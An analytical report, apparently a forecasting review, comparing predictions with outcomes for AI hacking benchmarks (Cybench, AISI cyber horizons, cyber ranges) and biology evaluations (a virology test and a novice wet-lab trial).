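Here a, b, c and d are numbers chosen to fit the data, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The score rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again as it nears 100%. For RE-Bench, where scores can go above 1, the researchers made the curve level off at 1.67. To forecast January 2026, they put that date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second.

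Only the second step differs between benchmarks, so if the researchers misjudged how fast AI was improving overall, the error would push all three forecasts in the same direction. The formula is therefore a good test of whether one shared mistake can explain the errors on hacking and on coding.

The researchers chose the method after comparing six on 38 older models. In each test, they fitted the equations to earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The chosen method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. A method that replaced the Elo rating with a summary of other benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2, but those scores were not always available for the newest models. Some of the tests predicted only about two months ahead, so errors over a year could easily be larger.

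The forecasters made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The low-effort forecast assumed a simple agent, meaning an AI model with a few basic tools for running commands and editing files. The high-effort forecast also used the best publicly reported results, which usually came from more elaborate agents. For RE-Bench, the forecasters had only data from METR, which had not tried hard to maximize the models' performance.

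| Benchmark | Best score known | Low-effort forecast | High-effort forecast | Outcome | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.2% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% | 1.5 |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | 2.8 |

The ratios use the high-effort forecast where there is one, and the starting score for Cybench comes from the survey. The formula predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, close to the survey participants' forecasts of 88% and 62%. Both sets of forecasts were somewhat too high on coding and much too low on hacking.

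The SWE-bench miss of six points is well within the method's typical error. The Cybench miss of 16 points is larger than usual but not astonishing for a forecast nearly a year ahead. The forecast dates look worse. Pimpale and colleagues expected a Cybench score of 90% with high effort in December 2026, and were 95% sure it would come between April 2026 and April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran. Even if it had failed the benchmark's other five tasks, it would have scored 87.5%, so it either reached 90% before the range began or came within one task of it.

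### How comparable the test conditions were

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified five times, scored each run separately, and averaged the scores. Both forecasts were about a similar measure.

The same model set the Cybench record, with 82% on its first attempt at each task, averaged over repeated trials. Anthropic skipped one of the 40 tasks because of technical and time constraints, but counting it as a failure would lower the score only to about 80%. The survey's rules were looser than Anthropic's. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, allowed up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams in hacking competitions can usually submit more than one answer. Ten attempts could only have raised Opus 4.5's score, so the survey's progress ratio of 1.7 is, if anything, too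 low.

Under the survey's own rules, its forecast of 62% had been too low since at least October, so the error did not depend on the release of Opus 4.5 in late November, five weeks before the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, solved only 60% of tasks on a single attempt, but it solved 76.5% when it had ten attempts, on 37 of the 40 tasks. Counting the three missing tasks as failures still gives about 71%.

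RE-Bench is the hardest to compare. The outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test. The company left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five and kept the best result on most of them. The formula was based on results from less thorough testing, so its prediction should have come out lower.

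How much lower is uncertain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results give a hint. It scored 0.51 in the data behind the formula and 0.61 in the survey's background material, where it had 128 attempts at each task. If thorough testing adds only about 0.1, it explains a quarter of the 0.40 miss, though it may add more for stronger models. The survey's starting score already allowed many attempts, and its RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right. But Epoch AI notes that nobody had tested Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on RE-Bench, and either might have beaten Gemini, so the survey forecast could also be an underestimate.

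### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

Epoch AI draws two explanations from the reasons a few dozen participants wrote down. Some participants stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend in scores. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, because a high score suggests that a model can carry out cyberattacks, which invites scrutiny.

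If the second explanation is right, the forecasters misjudged companies rather than AI. Someone could have believed that the best model would solve 80% of the tasks and still have forecast 62% because she expected the company to withhold the result. That expectation had some basis, since o3 had no public Cybench score months after its announcement. But the question was about the best published score from any developer, so withholding would have kept the answer down only if every leading developer did it. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) instead advertised that the success rate of its models had doubled in six months, and presented this as good news for people who protect computer systems.

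The formula allows a rough test of both explanations, because it extends a trend and has no term for secrecy. If the participants' 20-point miss came entirely from ignoring the trend and expecting secrecy, the formula should have predicted about 82%. It predicted 66%, only four points above the participants' forecast. Most of the miss therefore probably had some other cause, or at least would have happened anyway.

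Faster progress from reasoning models, which spend more computing power working through a problem before they answer, probably explains part of why the formula's forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because nearly all their data came from before these models. A defender of the two explanations could fairly object that the low forecast therefore reflects a problem specific to the formula. But reasoning models also got better at fixing software, where the formula's forecast was too high, and faster overall progress cannot by itself explain errors in opposite directions.

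The high-effort forecast for SWE-bench Verified was already near the top of the scale. The one for Cybench was in the middle, where the S-curve is steep, so faster progress would have added far more points on Cybench. That can explain why Cybench was underestimated more, but not why SWE-bench scores fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI also finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, and doubts that faulty questions held the best score down to 81%. Test effort may be part of the explanation, because developers had spent years tuning agents for SWE-bench and had hardly begun on Cybench.

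Companies also started to work on hacking skill directly. Anthropic assigned a small research team to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing weaknesses in code, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. Participants could have anticipated such a decision, although a formula fitted to chat ratings could not account for it. Several participants forecast high SWE-bench scores because companies train models to do well on it, but few seem to have expected the same for a skill that is useful to criminals as well as defenders. Yet when Opus 4.5 improved further, Anthropic considered the gain in line with general improvements in coding and in long tasks. Nobody has separated the effect of the special training from that of general progress, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to the forecasting error.

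Participants who expected more from AI did better on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The AI Futures Project staff who shared their forecasts did particularly well on it. But one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected too much. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she also expected too much on most benchmarks. Raising all the forecasts would have corrected the one for Cybench but made others worse. So a general tendency to underestimate AI does not explain this group's error on Cybench, although it might explain the error in groups that expected less.

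### What one hazard benchmark can show

If danger had nothing to do with forecasting errors, there would still be about a one in five chance that Cybench had the highest of the five progress ratios, so its top rank is weak evidence of a bias specific to dangerous capabilities. In the formula's forecasts, RE-Bench had a higher ratio than Cybench.

The gap between Cybench and the next benchmark in the survey is also small when counted in tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks it attempted. If it had solved 28, the progress ratio on Cybench would have been the same as on OSWorld. That ratio would still have been above 1, so it is fairly certain that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, but less certain where Cybench ranks among the benchmarks.

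OSWorld scores from 2024 and late 2025 are not strictly comparable, because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. If forecasters really did underestimate the scores, they may have misjudged what the test requires. Those with low forecasts tended to think that a model would have to understand what was on the screen, which language models found hard, but a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands. This ordinary mistake about a benchmark does not suggest that people treat dangerous skills differently.

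The line between hazard and general benchmarks is unclear. The survey included RE-Bench as a measure of how well AI can do AI research. Google DeepMind uses the same test to judge whether a model is near a danger level in its safety policy, the point at which AI could do the work of any of the company's teams working to improve AI. If RE-Bench counts as a hazard benchmark, the survey gives weaker evidence of a bias specific to hazard forecasts, because its RE-Bench forecast was nearly right, while the formula gives stronger evidence, because RE-Bench was its worst miss. If RE-Bench counts as a general benchmark, these effects are reversed.

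Both methods produced forecasts that were too low on Cybench, so the survey participants were probably not just careless. But both forecasts were checked against the same Claude model's results on the same 40 tasks, so they are not two separate tests of whether people underestimate dangerous skills. Evidence of a bias specific to hacking would have to include similar errors on other hacking tests and with other models.

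## Forecasts of AI hacking ability against what models did

Results on other hacking tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, largely with its own private tasks.

### The UK institute's cyber time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies time horizons to hacking. In each task, a model must find and use a weakness in a small, self-contained computer system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and estimated the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

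To measure the speed of progress, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at any given time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated D at 8 months. In February 2026 it put D at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

The two estimates soon produce very different forecasts. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. After two years, the faster trend gives a horizon more than four times as long as the slower one. On the slower trend, the horizon would reach 94 minutes after 20 months instead of 12.

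AISI did not offer either curve as a forecast. It calls the curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the 8-month figure, describes that figure as an upper bound, so AISI already thought that horizons might be doubling faster. The curves are still useful for judging forecasts, because a sensible forecaster without special information would extend the recent trend.

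Part of the revision probably comes from the choice of starting date. The chart behind the 8-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals and also found a shorter doubling time in the more recent period. It estimated 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

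General capability also began to improve faster at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. So a forecaster who extended the long-run trend would have underestimated both hacking ability and general capability.

### Two models above both trends

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Both were well above the faster, 4.7-month trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, the slower trend gives just under half an hour by April 2026 and the faster one about 40 minutes. In a later analysis, AISI put the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours under the same test conditions. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, but the gap is large.

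It is harder to say exactly how far above the trend the two models were, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so both were close to the test's ceiling. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's later results support the faster trend, although they give no simple replacement for the 4.7-month figure. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when models could use 20 times as much compute on each task. If the doubling time under the old limit was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months under the higher one. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the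 April models' gains as some of the largest AISI had seen since it began testing.

AISI also built harder tests, but models soon solved those too. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results.

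Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is good evidence that even specialists who had seen the April results underestimated what came next, but de Zoete gave no date, so the size of the error is unknown. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, though counting only whether a model solves a range can make progress look more sudden than it is. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed an earlier AISI range but completed 28 of its 32 steps in its best attempt, only four fewer than Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it.

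### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to measure the April jump on a wider set of tests. The index uses a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. The paper compares each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

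The index mostly measures how well models exploit weaknesses in programs, which means making a program do something it should not. An attacker first has to find a weakness, but most of the benchmarks give the model information about one or place the model in a system known to have one. The benchmarks therefore show a large gain in exploiting weaknesses but provide much less evidence about finding them.

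Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at how many were being reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if anyone had spent as much on the search.

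### The sceptics' case

*How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, argues that there was hardly any jump in hacking ability. It fits a trend to each of several hacking benchmarks and pools the results. The median estimate is that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 1.36 months. Even the 90th percentile estimate for Mythos Preview is 2.6 months.

Sceptics rely heavily on the similarity between the two models. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites these scores to argue that restricting access to one model achieves little. Sceptics reason that Mythos Preview could hardly be exceptional if a model OpenAI had put on general sale was just as good. However, the similarity does not show that the models were on trend, because two companies can make the same jump in the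 same month.

Epoch AI attributes most of the disagreement to when the tests were run. Some of the early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The essay's best evidence against a jump was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspects that this benchmark leaves little room for higher scores, partly because its instructions do not make clear that a model must use one particular weakness. Two newer, harder benchmarks showed large differences between the models.

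The later evidence makes Epoch AI's estimate more convincing than the essay's, at least for exploiting weaknesses. One of the essay's objections still matters, though. Epoch AI dates other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Companies often have a model for months before they sell it, so Mythos Preview was bound to look somewhat early. Each month between its announcement and a public release would take a month off its lead.

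The sceptics have a stronger case about AI's ability to find weaknesses. Developers of curl, a heavily audited code library, used Mythos Preview to check their code. The model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the tools they had used before.

Epoch AI replies that curl was perhaps the hardest available test, because its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, leaving little for Mythos Preview to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered. This is plausible, but Epoch AI concedes by it that a large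 jump in finding weaknesses is unproven. The claim that AI hacking surprised forecasters in April should therefore refer only to exploiting weaknesses.

### *AI 2027*'s hacking forecasts

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, was unusually accurate about hacking. In April 2025 it predicted that the best Cybench score would rise from 40% in December 2024 to 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. The best public score at the end of 2025 was 82%. The score had therefore risen 42 percentage points against a predicted 40, a progress ratio of 1.05, compared with 1.7 for the AI Digest survey and 1.5 for the formula.

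The forecast was still probably slightly too low. Dean was predicting the score of the best model inside any leading American company, which he expected to be ahead of public models, and he allowed ten attempts at each task. The 82% came from a public model on its first attempts. But he also required the AI to cost no more than a human doing the same work, and the published scores do not show whether it did. The forecast of 100% for December 2026 was met or nearly met early, either by Opus 4.6 in February or by Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have essentially reached the top of the benchmark.

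Dean had a few more months of results than the other forecasters, but a straight-line forecast would have done about as well even in November 2024. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), and the best score was 35% when the survey opened at the end of November. A straight line through those two points reaches about 80% at the end of 2025. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the line may have been accurate by luck, but it supports Epoch AI's view that many survey participants did not extend the existing trend.

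Dean's other main prediction was about what he calls the hacking horizon. This is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time for no more than a top team of five professionals would cost. Length is measured by how long the team would need. He expected the horizon to grow from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes a year later and 5 hours in December 2026. This implies a doubling time of about 5 months, close to AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months. He then expected much faster growth, to 24 hours by April 2027 and 400 hours by August.

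The forecast growth rate was therefore about right until the April models, but the forecast levels are hard to check because the published measurements use individual experts instead of teams of five. Lyptus Research found that the best models of February 2026 could complete three-hour tasks half the time. Dean's forecast for that month was a little over an hour, which looks much too low. But he assumed that competition-style tasks are easier than ordinary hacking and divided their lengths by five to allow for this. With the same adjustment, three hours becomes 36 minutes, and his forecast looks too high.

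He was also about right on how far Chinese companies would trail American ones. Interpolating between the dates in his table gives a predicted gap in Cybench scores of about nine months at the end of 2025 and six months at the end of 2026. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

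*AI 2027*'s forecast was about right or slightly low for Cybench, but far too high for SWE-bench Verified. This fits the pattern in the AI Digest survey but does not independently confirm it, because both comparisons rely on the same Cybench result.

### Forecasts without numbers

Few forecasts from 2022 to 2024 can be scored. Cybench was not released until August 2024, and AISI published its first cyber doubling time at the end of 2025, so earlier forecasters had no comparable measure to predict. Official assessments tended to describe the expected change without quantifying it. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged it 95% to 100% likely that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. This was almost certainly correct, but it would also have been correct if AI had improved half as fast.

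An expert assessment from October 2025 described significant weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance, and concluded that the main near-term threat was people working with AI (*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)). About six months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network from start to finish. The network was small and weakly defended, so this does not show that the main threat had changed, but the weakness had become much smaller.

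After the launch of Mythos Preview, the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would have similar capabilities in about six months. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the company shortened this estimate within weeks. The revision suggests that the company came to see its first forecast as too slow, but it doesn't show whether that forecast was wrong.

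### Whether hacking surprised people more than general capability

The best comparison would test the same model on both hacking and general capabilities. Mythos Preview has no official score on the general Epoch Capabilities Index, but *How good is Mythos?* uses published results and Epoch AI's code to estimate a score of 160.4, or 161.5 with a better selection of benchmarks. These estimates put the model one to two months ahead of the general trend.

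| Measure | Hacking | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | 7 months (3 to 13) | 1 to 2 months (−1 to 4.5) |
| GPT-5.5's lead over the trend | 3 months (1 to 5) | About 1 month |
| Doubling time since late 2024, at 80% success | 4.7 months | 4.2 months, for software tasks |

The general figure for GPT-5.5 is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores for the more powerful Pro version. The Pro version scored 161.7, which is 3.2 points above the record set seven weeks earlier. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the gain over those seven weeks would have been about two points.

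On these figures, both models jumped further in hacking than in general capability. The ranges overlap, but Mythos Preview is unlikely to have had a general lead of seven months. That lead would have required a score of about 167, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the public record two months later with only 162.5.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, however, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead in general capability as well. But Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier ones, and some of the gain was catching up with other companies. Anthropic's best model scored 155.0 on Epoch AI's index in February, and OpenAI's best scored 158.6 by March. Compared with all companies' models, the jump in general capability was much smaller.

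The doubling times do not show the same difference. AISI calculated the 4.2 months for software from METR's results, using the same success rate and nearly the same period as for its own cyber estimate. At these rates, software horizons grow about sevenfold in a year and cyber horizons about sixfold, so hacking ability grew slightly more slowly, if anything. This gap is too small to mean much, since leaving out a single model can change the cyber estimate to as little as 4.1 months or as much as 5.0.

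However, including Mythos Preview shortens the software trend's doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, while AISI found the model far above the cyber trend. This is further evidence that the April jump was larger in hacking. But only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say little about how far beyond that length the model's ability extended.

Until early 2026, hacking and software skill grew at about the same rate, and extending each trend would have produced about equally accurate forecasts. In April, hacking moved further ahead of its trend than software skill did, perhaps by several months. AISI suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That would explain the similar long-run rates, but not the larger jump in hacking in April.

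General capability also improved faster than its trend. The best score on the general index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice the gain that the trend implied. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy during the same five months, so the surprise at AISI may have had more to do with how fast AI was improving overall than with hacking in particular.

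## Biology forecasts of test scores and of practical help to novices

A hacking test is close to real hacking because both take place on a computer. In biology, a model can answer questions about an experiment, but somebody still has to carry it out by hand. Forecasters erred in opposite directions in the Forecasting Research Institute's two biology studies, one of which covers answering questions and the other practical work.

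### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, who drew on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

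To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from the areas they considered their specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, but on the whole test. In a fairer comparison, using only the questions each virologist was given, o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

Specialists did badly in their own fields because the answer key records the solution that a few virologists agreed was right, and individual virologists often gave a different one. SecureBio thinks that models do well because they learned from the writing of many experts, so they tend to give the consensus answer. A high score shows that a model agrees with experts, but not that an experiment would work if someone followed its advice. Developers acknowledge a similar limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, treats the test as a measure of risky knowledge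 rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, a higher standard than outperforming an individual virologist. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median answer was after 2030.

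A team can pool its members' knowledge, so o3's lead over individuals did not show that it could beat a team. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a separate study with SecureBio to measure how well teams performed, and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. The question was about beating that team rather than matching it, but the difference matters little compared with a forecast error of more than five years.

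### Why the forecast was so late

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and the participants did not know that SecureBio was already testing models. OpenAI announced o3 during those months. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1, the model before o3, beat 89% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

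SecureBio did not reveal these results until April 2025, so forecasters had no trend in scores to extend, unlike participants in the AI Digest survey, who had one for Cybench. Steinhardt's good forecasts for mathematics came from looking closely at what models could already do. For virology, that would have meant trying the models on laboratory problems, and few virologists seem to have done so. SecureBio asked some of the people who had worked on the test whether they used language models in their own work, and they all said no.

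The forecasters also had to guess how well virologists would do. SecureBio had expected individual experts to score higher than they did. If the forecasters expected this too, they overestimated the score AI had to match, and part of their error came from misjudging virologists rather than AI. Nobody has measured how large that part was.

AI Frontiers argues that the scores should not have surprised anyone, because models had been improving in every science tested. The error resembles those on general benchmarks. The expert panel was also about five years off on LiveCodeBench Pro, so the virology forecast is weak evidence that experts underestimate dangerous skills in particular.

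The same survey covered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. When the institute published its results, AI had clearly reached one, matching the team's level on the virology test, and had probably reached a second, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Forecasts for the other capabilities could still turn out to be right or even too early. So far, the study therefore provides only one or two large underestimates of AI progress.

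### Predicting the laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, ran its trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Staff provided the necessary materials along with some irrelevant ones, and participants had to work out for themselves what to use and how.

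Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would finish all three tasks. These were the median answers:

| Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The medians of the other 30 forecasters, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

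Virologists were furthest off, mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They predicted that 30% would succeed, more than four times the actual share, and this overestimate accounts for about two-thirds of their error on the group with AI. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI, so almost all of their error was about AI's effect.

The virologists expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Perhaps people who have done these procedures for years forget how hard they are for a beginner. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups came out in the same order more than three-quarters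 of the time.

Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, made a similar mistake. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, which also made the tasks look easier than they were. They note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments too. The error may reflect a general tendency to overestimate the effect of whatever an experiment tests.

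The trial forecasts also did not require predicting AI progress. Participants were already using the models when Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, so forecasters only had to judge how much existing models would help a beginner. If they overestimated this help, they misjudged how far a model's knowledge carries over into practice.

### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people finished all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. The forecasters' medians of 12% without AI and 27% with it imply a multiple of 2.25, which lies inside that interval, so the trial does not rule out that they were right about AI's relative effect.

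The result does rule out the success rate they expected with AI. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would still have been below 1%. The result is weaker evidence against the forecast for the internet group. If the true rate had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%.

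The expected gain of 15 percentage points was also clearly too large. For AI to add 15 points, at least 15% of the AI group would have to succeed, and the result makes that very unlikely. But a gain that is small in percentage points can still be large in relative terms. If AI had raised the success rate from 4% to 8%, it would have doubled the number of capable novices while adding only four points.

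The trial was too small to detect such an effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time if AI had doubled the odds of success, and 73% of the time if AI had tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

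More people completed single tasks, so the separate success rates are more informative:

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The groups differed most in growing cells. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. On the other four tasks, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

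Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The AI group was also ahead at nearly every intermediate step. These leads are not separate confirmations, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the whole sequence. The results suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a little, and they rule out help on the scale that most forecasters expected.

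### Why test scores and practical help diverged

One explanation is that written tests don't measure hands-on skill. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see how someone handles the equipment. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. The forecasters, who also hadn't used AI in the trial, overestimated its help as the group without AI did.

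However, the pattern across tasks fits this explanation poorly. The AI group had its clearest lead in growing cells, where experts had expected sterile technique and a practised eye to matter most. It had no lead in assembling DNA, although people can do the first step, working out which pieces fit together and by what method, entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, studied that task using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen the right ones, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA. This made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

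But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Models had often given wrong advice, so about half of those who got started failed because of a purely intellectual mistake, before their manual skill could matter.

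The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who picked the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even among them, more than half failed, so hands-on skill was still a large obstacle, though the reanalysis shows it was not the only one.

Novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training before the trial, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Some hardly used the models. A co-author of the trial explains in a post for METR (2026) that this kind of trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. The co-author adds that tools built on a model can take months to appear, so a trial held soon after the model's release might miss some of its eventual usefulness.

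If poor use of the models was the main problem, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that they did better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit from heavier use, and people who were struggling may have asked the models more questions, which would hide any benefit.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written prompts than 2026 models do. A novice's prompting skill therefore matters less with a better model, and some failures that look like poor use were caused by the models' limitations.

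The effect of the trial's length is harder to assess. The AI group started more of the tasks and got further in them, so more time might have turned some of that progress into successes. But the internet group would also have finished more tasks, and we cannot tell from the data which group would have gained more.

Rodriguez and colleagues have the best evidence that the models were simply too weak, since 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts. But like the virology test, this is evidence about the quality of written advice, since nobody followed the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

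Newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents only the information the scientists had at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The researchers graded the agents on about 20 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

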